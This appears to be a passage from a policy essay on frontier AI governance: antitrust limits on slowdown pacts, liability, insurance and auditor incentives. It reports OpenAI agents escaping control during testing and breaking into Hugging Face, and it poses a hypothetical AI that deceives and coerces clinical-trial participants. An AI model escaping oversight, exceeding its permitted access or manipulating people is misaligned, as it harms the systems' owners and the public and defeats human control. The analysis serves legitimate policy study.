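These examples show that safety practices can spread between competitors, though it is hard to say how much credit Anthropic deserves, because other companies may have expected governments to demand such policies anyway. The practices that spread were fairly cheap. Anthropic says it could introduce its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost. A published framework costs even less, and it is a proxy for safety that a developer can adopt without becoming much safer. The promise to pause would have cost far more if it had applied, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching the levels at which it expected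 to have to pause.

Customer demand may explain part of the race to the top, but not precautions that mainly protect outsiders and delay a release. Developers have good reason to want an agreement that binds their rivals to those precautions too.

### Why developers can't simply agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that putting this into practice would be harder.

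One obstacle is antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, and may usually follow a rival's public example, but a deal between rivals to hold back better products looks much like a cartel. Amodei wrote that coordinating on speed would require an antitrust waiver from the government, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers soon cited both statements in a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI down. They built their complaint from the companies' public remarks.

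Regulators could reasonably suspect that an agreement to slow down is a cartel. The common rule in Gan's model is the speed that maximises the developers' combined value, which is exactly what a profit-seeking cartel would choose. In the model, that speed also makes a catastrophe much less likely. But a court can't easily tell whether companies have slowed down to avoid a disaster or to save money on research and keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

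American law already leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. A shared method for testing models would be easier to defend on this basis than a limit on how fast anyone may improve them, but Gan's results suggest that the limit would reduce the risk much more. If a government imposed the limit, developers would not need to agree on one among themselves.

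Even if developers were allowed to cooperate, they would still be tempted to cheat. If every developer slows down equally, each keeps the same chance of winning, but any of them can improve its chances by secretly speeding up. To catch a cheater, someone would have to check how much computing power each company uses for capability research, including work on unannounced models.

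## Liability for harm and compulsory insurance

If courts make each developer pay for the harm its AI does, a developer that rushes can expect to pay more, whatever its rivals do. Liability law therefore doesn't need rivals to cooperate or somebody to check that they keep their word, as an agreement to slow down does.

### How liability sets the level of care

A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will keep spending on safety as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. This is also what society would want, and no official has to work out which precautions are best.

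Suppose a model could cause an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and its developer has $10 billion in assets. It can choose from four levels of precaution (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of accident | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus what the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Basic | 5 | 1 in 2,500 | 45 | 9 |
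| Thorough | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 21 |
| Extreme | 35 | 1 in 20,000 | 40 | 35.5 |

Society does best with thorough precautions, and so would a developer that could pay the full $100 billion. But this developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so it chooses basic precautions, which make the accident four times as likely. This is the same judgment-proof problem as in the release example. The economist Steven Shavell analysed it in the 1980s.

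The size of the shortfall depends on how well precautions work. If the chance of an accident is k divided by safety spending, the developer's cheapest choice is

safety spending = √(k × L)

where L is the most it could have to pay. A developer whose assets cover only 1% of the possible harm will then spend 10% of the right amount.

Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect, and a study of oil and gas drilling suggests that compulsory insurance can reduce it. He also describes an opposite effect. When a company is likely to go bankrupt, some of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to its victims, so its owners don't bear the full cost of those precautions. But this hardly matters for a rare catastrophe, because the company will probably never go bankrupt and its owners bear nearly the full cost of precautions.

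The standard of liability also matters. Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under *strict liability* it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Trout notes that in practice courts judge reasonable care largely by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so developers that are all equally careless may owe nothing. Weil prefers strict liability partly because it rewards a developer for inventing better precautions, while negligence only rewards it for adopting established ones.

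Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If developers must also insure against those injuries, they will pass the cost on in their prices, and people will pay twice for overlapping cover. The extra safety may not be worth the added cost. The objection is serious for everyday injuries but weaker for catastrophes, which ordinary policies mostly exclude.

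### Harm that nobody pays for

Even a developer that can afford to pay damages may not have to pay them. Suppose the developer in the table had $100 billion, but victims could prove that its model was responsible in only one case out of four. Thorough precautions would cost it $22.5 million in total and basic ones $15 million, so it would again choose the basic ones.

It could often be difficult to prove that a particular developer's AI contributed to a harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of a criminal who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write an attack. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which developer's AI it was.

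Lawsuits can also come too late. Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the most expensive suits followed decades later. By then a company may no longer exist, and the managers who took the risk have usually left.

Liability can't make a developer pay for speeding up the AI race. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI hurries in response and releases something harmful. No court would hold Meta responsible. Liability would also fail if an accident killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, because nobody could sue.

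### Making developers pay for near misses

Because a company can pay only so much, Weil proposes charging it for catastrophes that nearly happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and the drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also decides that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each patient another $20 million in *punitive damages* (damages beyond the victim's own loss). The developer may be able to pay this $2 billion, though it could never pay the $1 trillion if the catastrophe happened.

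He gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive damages for one victim = N × (C₁ / C) × (E₁ / E)

N is the expected harm too large for the developer to pay for. C₁ is the victim's compensation, and C is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. E₁ measures how much precautions against this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E is the average of this measure across all the injuries. E₁ is 1 if halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10%.

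The size of the award depends heavily on how C is estimated. Suppose the system had only a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident that exposed the danger. With an award of $2 billion, the developer would expect to pay just $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the nine cases in ten that produce no lawsuit. The formula gives $20 billion if C is the harm the developer should have expected in advance, or $1 million. But Weil suggests estimating C from the harm the system actually did, or $10 million, which makes the award ten times too small.

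If the chance of a warning accident were 1 in 1,000, the right award would be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his scheme doesn't work well when such warnings are unlikely.

Developers could also game it. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that there is a "potential Goodhart problem", because companies might eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. This is why he puts so much weight on E₁. If a developer can make its system behave well in clinical trials without making it less dangerous elsewhere, a clinical trial is a poor basis for punitive damages. But somebody has to estimate E₁, and there is no established method for doing so.

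The scheme also makes admitting an accident much more costly. A developer that hid the clinical trial failure would save $10 million without punitive damages and just over $2 billion with them.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times larger. He thinks state courts could relax these rules, but would prefer legislators to do it, since developers need to know the rules before they decide what to release. He answers the objection that N is guesswork by arguing that any regulator has to guess at the same risk, and has to do so without the information a failure would provide.

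### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. They did limited damage but showed that they could do more, which is close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and was testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

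California's suit alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

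The case is at its first stage, and the allegations are unproven. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (23 November 2026) covers only the filing.

California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and under the law of *public nuisance*, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The state isn't asking OpenAI to pay for a catastrophe that might have happened.

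The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $400,000 for 80 incidents, but it could be $5 billion if the court counted each of a million users who had relied on a false promise. The court orders may matter more, and they would work much like direct oversight, with a judge in place of a regulator.

California has a big advantage because OpenAI has publicly acknowledged what its agents did. Other incidents are harder to establish. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. If this is true,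 even an attorney general with legal powers struggled to find out how often OpenAI's tests went wrong, and an injured member of the public would have much less chance of doing so.

A Florida suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, is a more direct test of liability for harm. It includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

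### What insurance adds

An insurer agrees to pay claims against a developer, up to a limit, in return for a yearly premium. This can help with the judgment-proof problem because the developer has to pay for the risk every year instead of gambling that no accident will happen. A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance, so the law would have to require it.

However, insurance causes moral hazard, meaning people take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 billion, and can halve that chance by spending $4 million on precautions. Without insurance, it will spend the money, because that saves $5 million in expected losses. With full insurance at a fixed premium, it saves nothing by being careful. If the insurer can see the precautions and cuts the premium by $5 million, the developer has a reason to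 take them again.

Insurers have several ways to limit moral hazard:

| What the insurer does | Why it may help | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Charges riskier developers more | Precautions save the developer money | The insurer can't tell which developers are riskier |
| Leaves the developer to pay part of each claim | The developer still loses money in an accident | The developer goes bankrupt in a catastrophe anyway |
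| Requires certain safeguards | The developer can't get cover without them | The safeguards don't work or exist only on paper |
| Inspects the developer | The insurer finds faults and false answers | A rival insurer offers cover without inspecting |
| Excludes some risks | The developer still bears those risks | Nobody inspects for them, and victims may go unpaid |

Insurers also can't offer enough cover to solve the judgment-proof problem for the largest accidents. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In the earlier example, the developer would choose thorough precautions only if it and its insurer together had more than $50 billion at stake. It has $10 billion, so it would need more than $40 billion of cover, which is over twice Trout's estimate.

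The biggest developers already stand to lose much more than $20 billion. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion in the figures Trout used, and about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public. Trout was surprised to conclude that the judgment-proof problem isn't the main reason to insure frontier developers. He doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman would act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The case for insurance therefore depends more on what the insurer makes developers do than on the insurer's money.

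### When insurers reduce harm

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, first asks what makes uninsured companies careless, since an insurer can't improve the behavior of a company that already takes the right amount of care. He then asks whether insurers are able and willing to correct this carelessness.

Trout argues that frontier AI developers are racing for customers, and that each gains only part of the benefit from safety research its rivals can copy. The most ambitious developer may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers are usually more cautious, and an insurer that covers the whole industry has a reason to pay for research that helps all of it. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout compares this to fire insurance. A company that insures every house on a street gains when fireproofing one house also protects its neighbours, a benefit the homeowner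 ignores.

Insurers make more effort when the possible loss is large and they cover only a few big customers. Studies of pollution fit this pattern, since insurance seems to have made companies more careless about small, frequent leaks in some cases, but more careful about catastrophic ones. Trout also finds that insurers do better when they specialise in one industry, and when strict liability makes it harder to save money by arguing in court.

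He therefore opposes a broad law that would require many AI companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risks from claims, while large companies like Google would use *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Trout's preferred law would apply only to a few frontier developers and to specific catastrophic risks. These developers would need at least $2 billion of cover from a highly rated insurer, and a developer's own captive insurer wouldn't count. Insurers told Trout that the ordinary market probably wouldn't supply much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make existing insurers cover them jointly if they didn't form one.

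For smaller policies, insurers suggested premiums of roughly 6% to 10% of the amount covered. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which a company with Anthropic's revenue could easily afford. A 50% discount would save a safe developer $100 million, but two months of extra testing cost $200 million in the release example, so the lower premium alone might not persuade it to wait. An insurer would have far more influence if it could prevent the release by refusing cover.

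A mutual's members know the technology and can share staff, but they have a common interest in lenient rules. Trout acknowledges that under negligence law, a single insurer for the whole industry might resist safety research that raised the standard of reasonable care, because its customers would owe more. Strict liability would remove that motive.

Another way to give developers a stake in one another's safety is to make them share any damages that a bankrupt rival can't pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that this would encourage them to monitor and perhaps insure each other. Rivals may notice risks that outsiders miss, but they would also have a reason to help hide an accident they would have to pay for.

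### The nuclear precedent

Trout's best example is nuclear power. American power companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers didn't want to sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy insurance, limited their liability and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers then formed a joint organisation, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect plants and rate their risk, and it charges riskier plants more. The ratings broadly match the government regulator's findings.

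Its members also seem to have judged the risk fairly well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' figure implies an accident every 4 years, and the government's implies one every 200. A 1992 review of the accident record found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Insurers have a commercial reason to guess high, because a higher estimate justifies a larger premium, but an insurer that underestimated the risk fiftyfold would be a poor judge of safety.

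Weil thinks the nuclear model is wrong for AI. The Price-Anderson Act limits what operators can owe, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents. He considers this tolerable for reactors, because regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. Trout accepts a limit on liability if it is high enough, arguing that developers probably wouldn't take much more care to avoid a larger loss. Nuclear insurers have never offered very much cover, and after inflation their maximum is not substantially higher than in 1957.

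Reactors are also easier to inspect than AI models because they stay in one place and change slowly, whereas a frontier developer may replace its main model several times a year.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance will turn out more like cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and computer failures. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers lacked data on how often they happened and what they cost. When criminals began holding more companies' data to ransom in 2019 and 2020, insurers were so unprepared that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

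Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They usually sent out long questionnaires, which missed important details about how a company had set up its defences. Closer inspections might have driven customers to competitors. Most insurers therefore based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less.

Trout answers that cyber insurers have priced the overall risk well. In 2017 an attack called NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. This shows that an insurer can make money from an industry without making anyone in it safer. To make money, it only needs to predict its customers' total losses, but to reward careful customers, it has to know which ones are careful. Trout concedes that the industry totals are little evidence of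 whether insurers can tell.

Insurers can still help by requiring particular safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits them with helping to make multi-factor authentication (asking users for a second proof of identity) a normal security measure. Requiring a safeguard works when it is effective and easy to check. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on which safeguards to require beyond broad ideas like audits and testing. They would rather start with laws that make developers report incidents, so that insurers and governments can learn from them.

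### Insurers are leaving

Many insurers would prefer not to cover AI. CSIS says that more than 60 of them applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state officials had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Specialist companies offer AI cover, but only up to about $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than a sixth of the minimum Trout proposes.

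A fault in one popular model could hurt thousands of businesses at once, which makes AI hard to insure. Insurers can usually count on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but claims from a shared fault would all arrive together.

CSIS worries mainly that businesses will stop using AI if they can't insure it. Exclusions are also a safety problem, because an insurer has no reason to inspect for a risk it doesn't cover. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, only developers rich enough to insure themselves could release a model, and they would be inspecting their own models.

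CSIS proposes that the federal government pay for the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents. This might bring insurers back, but would weaken their interest in preventing the worst accidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn regular payments, but can lose what they put up if a defined disaster happens. That could provide more cover without a government guarantee. But any definition of a disaster is a proxy, and a developer and its investors could argue over whether an event met the definition.

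### Lying to an insurer

A developer can cheat an insurer by giving false answers on a questionnaire, hiding past incidents or describing safeguards that it doesn't use. Suppose precautions costing $4 million would halve a developer's 1% risk of a $1 billion accident. If the developer only claims to have taken them, it gets the same premium discount and keeps the $4 million.

The insurer can refuse to pay if it discovers the lie after an accident. The developer faces an expected penalty of 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, multiplied by the chance of discovery. Honesty is cheaper if that chance is above 40%. The insurer has a strong incentive to investigate, since finding the lie would save it $1 billion. But its refusal could leave the victims unpaid, which compulsory insurance is supposed to prevent. A law could make the insurer pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer,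 but this would deter only developers that can afford to repay it.

AI Frontiers prefers insurers to auditors because an insurer that overlooks a fault may lose $2 billion. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they check, and may lose only some reputation for the same mistake.

For very rare disasters, though, an insurer can have surprisingly little at stake. The fault in the release example had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The insurer's expected loss on a $2 billion policy would be $200,000, which wouldn't pay for much inspection, although the expected harm to society was $500 million. An underwriter who sells a cheap policy may also have changed jobs before any claim arrives. Insurers are still more careful than the expected loss alone would make them, because they don't know how small the risk is until they have looked, and because a single huge claim threatens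 their survival, since regulators can take control of an insurer that runs short of capital.

An insurer may look hard for faults before it sells a policy, but after an accident it may help its customer hide the truth, because both save money if the victims can't prove their case. Schwarcz and Wolff report that the lawyers cyber insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes out in court. The insurers then can't learn which safeguards work. Strict liability would reduce the temptation to hide evidence, because victims wouldn't need to prove carelessness, but they would still have to prove that the developer's AI caused the harm.

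## What happens when the audited firm pays the auditor

Auditors have more reason than insurers to please the companies they check. A company needs a pass, and it can hire another auditor if the first refuses to give one.

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five more years. Reporting a serious fault would make the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, an expected loss of $2 million for the auditor. If the auditor hides the fault, there is a 5% chance that someone finds out and the auditor's whole business, worth $20 million, collapses. That is an expected loss of $1 million, so the auditor expects to lose less money by hiding the fault than by reporting it.

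A government could check more of the auditor's work. A 20% chance of discovery would raise the expected penalty to $4 million, making an honest report cheaper than a false one. The government could also stop clients from choosing their auditors, so that auditors wouldn't lose business by reporting honestly. An experiment in India tested both changes together.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution on three visits and reported the results to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report.

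Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. The researchers took all 473 plants that needed these audits in two regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, then randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. To check the auditors' readings, they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat some of the measurements unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are called *back-checks*.

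Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Auditors had reported most plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees on average |
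| Back-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings truly just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

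False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, although the last two rows show that auditors still skewed some results. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

The plants then polluted less. In a summary of the research, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28% and say that the state government adopted the reforms in January 2015. The researchers also tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300 per plant.

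However, the dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a heavy penalty. When the regulator found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

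The size of the reduction is also uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect nearly in half. The researchers think those readings were real, since the plants had long records of violations.

### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment tested the reforms as a package because there were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues have only weaker evidence on the individual parts. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new system when the accuracy pay began, but not at the other plants. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system plants after a back-check there showed them that such checks were possible.

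These reforms probably depend on one another. An auditor can accept a higher fee and do no extra work unless somebody checks the audits. Checks do less good if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. Randomly assigning auditors to firms won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emission standards. The state fixes the price of a test and inspects the garages, but customers choose which garage to use. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010, at more than 11,000 facilities.

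The state set the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages cared more about repairs. A typical Jeep Grand Cherokee needed about $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and about half of that was gross profit. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, so failing a car honestly could cost the garage far more than the fee.

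Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other test facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Each extra facility raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to more than 1% of the failures. The first nearby rival had roughly three times the average effect. They estimate that competition let at least 39,000 cars pass that should have failed over the four years.

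They acknowledge that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. But another pattern suggests that garages cheat to win or keep customers. Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, so they had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when more garages were nearby.

The other pattern is that competition had more effect where the test was easier to fake. A mechanic can erase the fault codes from a car's computer, but some sensors then show as "not ready" until someone has driven the car for a while. The rules allowed two such sensors on cars from 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones. A slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the harm from competition.

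In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of its garages, some of them undercover, and revoked or suspended 175 licences. Competition still affected the test results. Bennett and colleagues suggest that fixing a low price can make matters worse, because garages that can't attract customers with a discount may attract them with an easy pass. In Gujarat the fee was fixed too, but plants under the new system couldn't switch auditors.

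### Credit ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers and their bonds from AAA down to D, according to how likely they are to repay. Investors use the grades for free, while the borrower, or *issuer*, pays for them. It wasn't always so. The agencies used to charge investors, but they switched in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying was spreading and made ratings easy to share, as Becker and Milbourn note in *Reputation and competition* (2009). (This is Bo Becker, not the Becker who wrote about crime.)

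Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, when its rival Moody's already charged issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and rose to match them once issuers paid. They rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greater.

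A higher rating can still be accurate, so higher ratings from agencies that issuers pay are not clear evidence that payment buys leniency. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after Moody's and S&P began to charge issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that investors paid. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. The proposed explanation is that borrowers share confidential information with an agency they have hired.

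Both findings may be right, since a company that pays its auditor might get a more lenient grade and also share more information. An outsider who takes no money from the company has less reason to inflate its grade, but may also learn less about it.

Making the users pay doesn't necessarily remove the conflict either. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), investors' own preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. For example, an investor that already owns a bond would rather see a good rating. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

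More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower's rating falls. In one loan to Disney, a cut from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a cut from A to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year in interest. An impartial agency would ignore this difference.

Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. A one-standard-deviation increase in that cost lowered the chance of a downgrade by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or about 26% of the usual rate. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also appeared after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly hide their troubles, so a lack of information probably does not fully explain it.

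The American government had meanwhile reached large settlements with S&P and Moody's over the inflated ratings they gave mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Both agencies renewed their commitment to the quality of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that either agency became less lenient in this loan market afterwards.

The banks that made the loans seem to have known that the agency's grades could be biased, because they charged more interest when the agency had a stronger reason to be lenient. Investors who later bought the loans demanded much less extra interest for this risk. Experts can partly correct for a biased grade, but the people who most need an outside check are least able to do so.

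### Reputation and a new competitor

Rating agencies answer, with good reason, that nobody will pay for a rating that investors don't trust. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper from the Progressive Policy Institute think tank, Mandel (2020) argues that transparency and reputation have consistently produced strong and useful signals, even in uncertain times.

*Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) concluded that rating agencies' concern for their reputations outweighed their incentive to please clients. The study used data on about 2,000 rating changes to measure how far the bond market anticipated downgrades. If agencies held back bad news to please their clients, investors would have more time to anticipate the downgrade. The conclusion is compatible with Herpfer and Maturana's result, because an agency could be honest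 on the whole and still go easier on a client when a downgrade is expensive.

Reputation keeps an auditor honest only if the auditor has valuable future business to lose. Suppose an auditor could earn an extra $2 million by being lenient, with a 5% chance of a scandal that would destroy its future profits. If those profits are worth $60 million, being lenient has an expected cost of $3 million, so the auditor stays honest. If a new rival cuts those profits to $30 million, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and being lenient becomes profitable.

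Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this idea using Fitch's growth into a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded.

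The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. With little competition from Fitch, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. With a lot of competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The problem seems to lie in the ratings, not in Fitch having grown in industries where defaults were hard to predict, because company accounts predicted defaults just as well in those industries. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) scrutinized this interpretation in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examining the effect of Fitch's market share and weighing it against the view that agencies don't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

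Competition has had better effects elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn's 2009 draft cites a study in which S&P's entry into a market held by a monopolist made ratings of insurance companies more informative. It also cites research in which competition appeared to make stock analysts less biased. The draft points out that users of analysts' advice pay for it indirectly and can soon see whether a forecast was right. Most analysts' forecasts cover less than a year, while a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years.

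*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government credit ratings between 2000 and 2016, found that greater regulatory pressure weakened any tendency among agencies to inflate ratings to win business. It also found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did.

### Whether the conditions hold for AI

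Private checkers have told the truth most reliably under certain conditions, and frontier AI meets few of them today.

| Condition | Main evidence | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The client can't choose or dismiss the checker | Gujarat and New York | Not met where bills and accords let developers choose their auditors |
| The fee covers the work, whatever the result | Gujarat | Easy to arrange |
| Someone repeats a sample of the checks | Gujarat | Possible but expensive |
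| The test is hard to fake | Newer cars in New York | Often not met |
| Mistakes soon come to light | Stock analysts | Not met for rare catastrophes |
| The checker sees confidential information | Credit ratings | Mostly depends on the developer's consent |
| A bad result brings a penalty | Gujarat's dirtiest plants | Depends on the law |

Funding audits should be the easiest problem to solve. Developers could pay into a central fund, and even a very thorough audit would cost far less than the $200 million delay in the release example.

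The small number of clients is a harder problem. A Gujarat audit team could check up to 15 plants, so losing one client might cost it a fifteenth of its income. An AI auditor with four equal clients would lose a quarter. Paying and assigning auditors centrally would remove the threat of losing income this way, but an evaluator that takes no fee may still soften its report if the developer can refuse to let it back in. A legal right of access would therefore matter as much as independent payment.

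The credit rating evidence suggests that an auditor with few rivals has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues agree that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but say recent American experience shows this isn't enough without oversight. Random assignment, however, works best with a large pool of competent auditors. If only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, and one is much better than the others at finding cybersecurity risks, a random draw will often pick one of the weaker two.

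Changing auditors every year would also waste expertise, because each new team has to learn how the developer's systems work. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An AI auditor could then build up knowledge without the developer having the power to replace it, although a long relationship can make an auditor too friendly with the developer.

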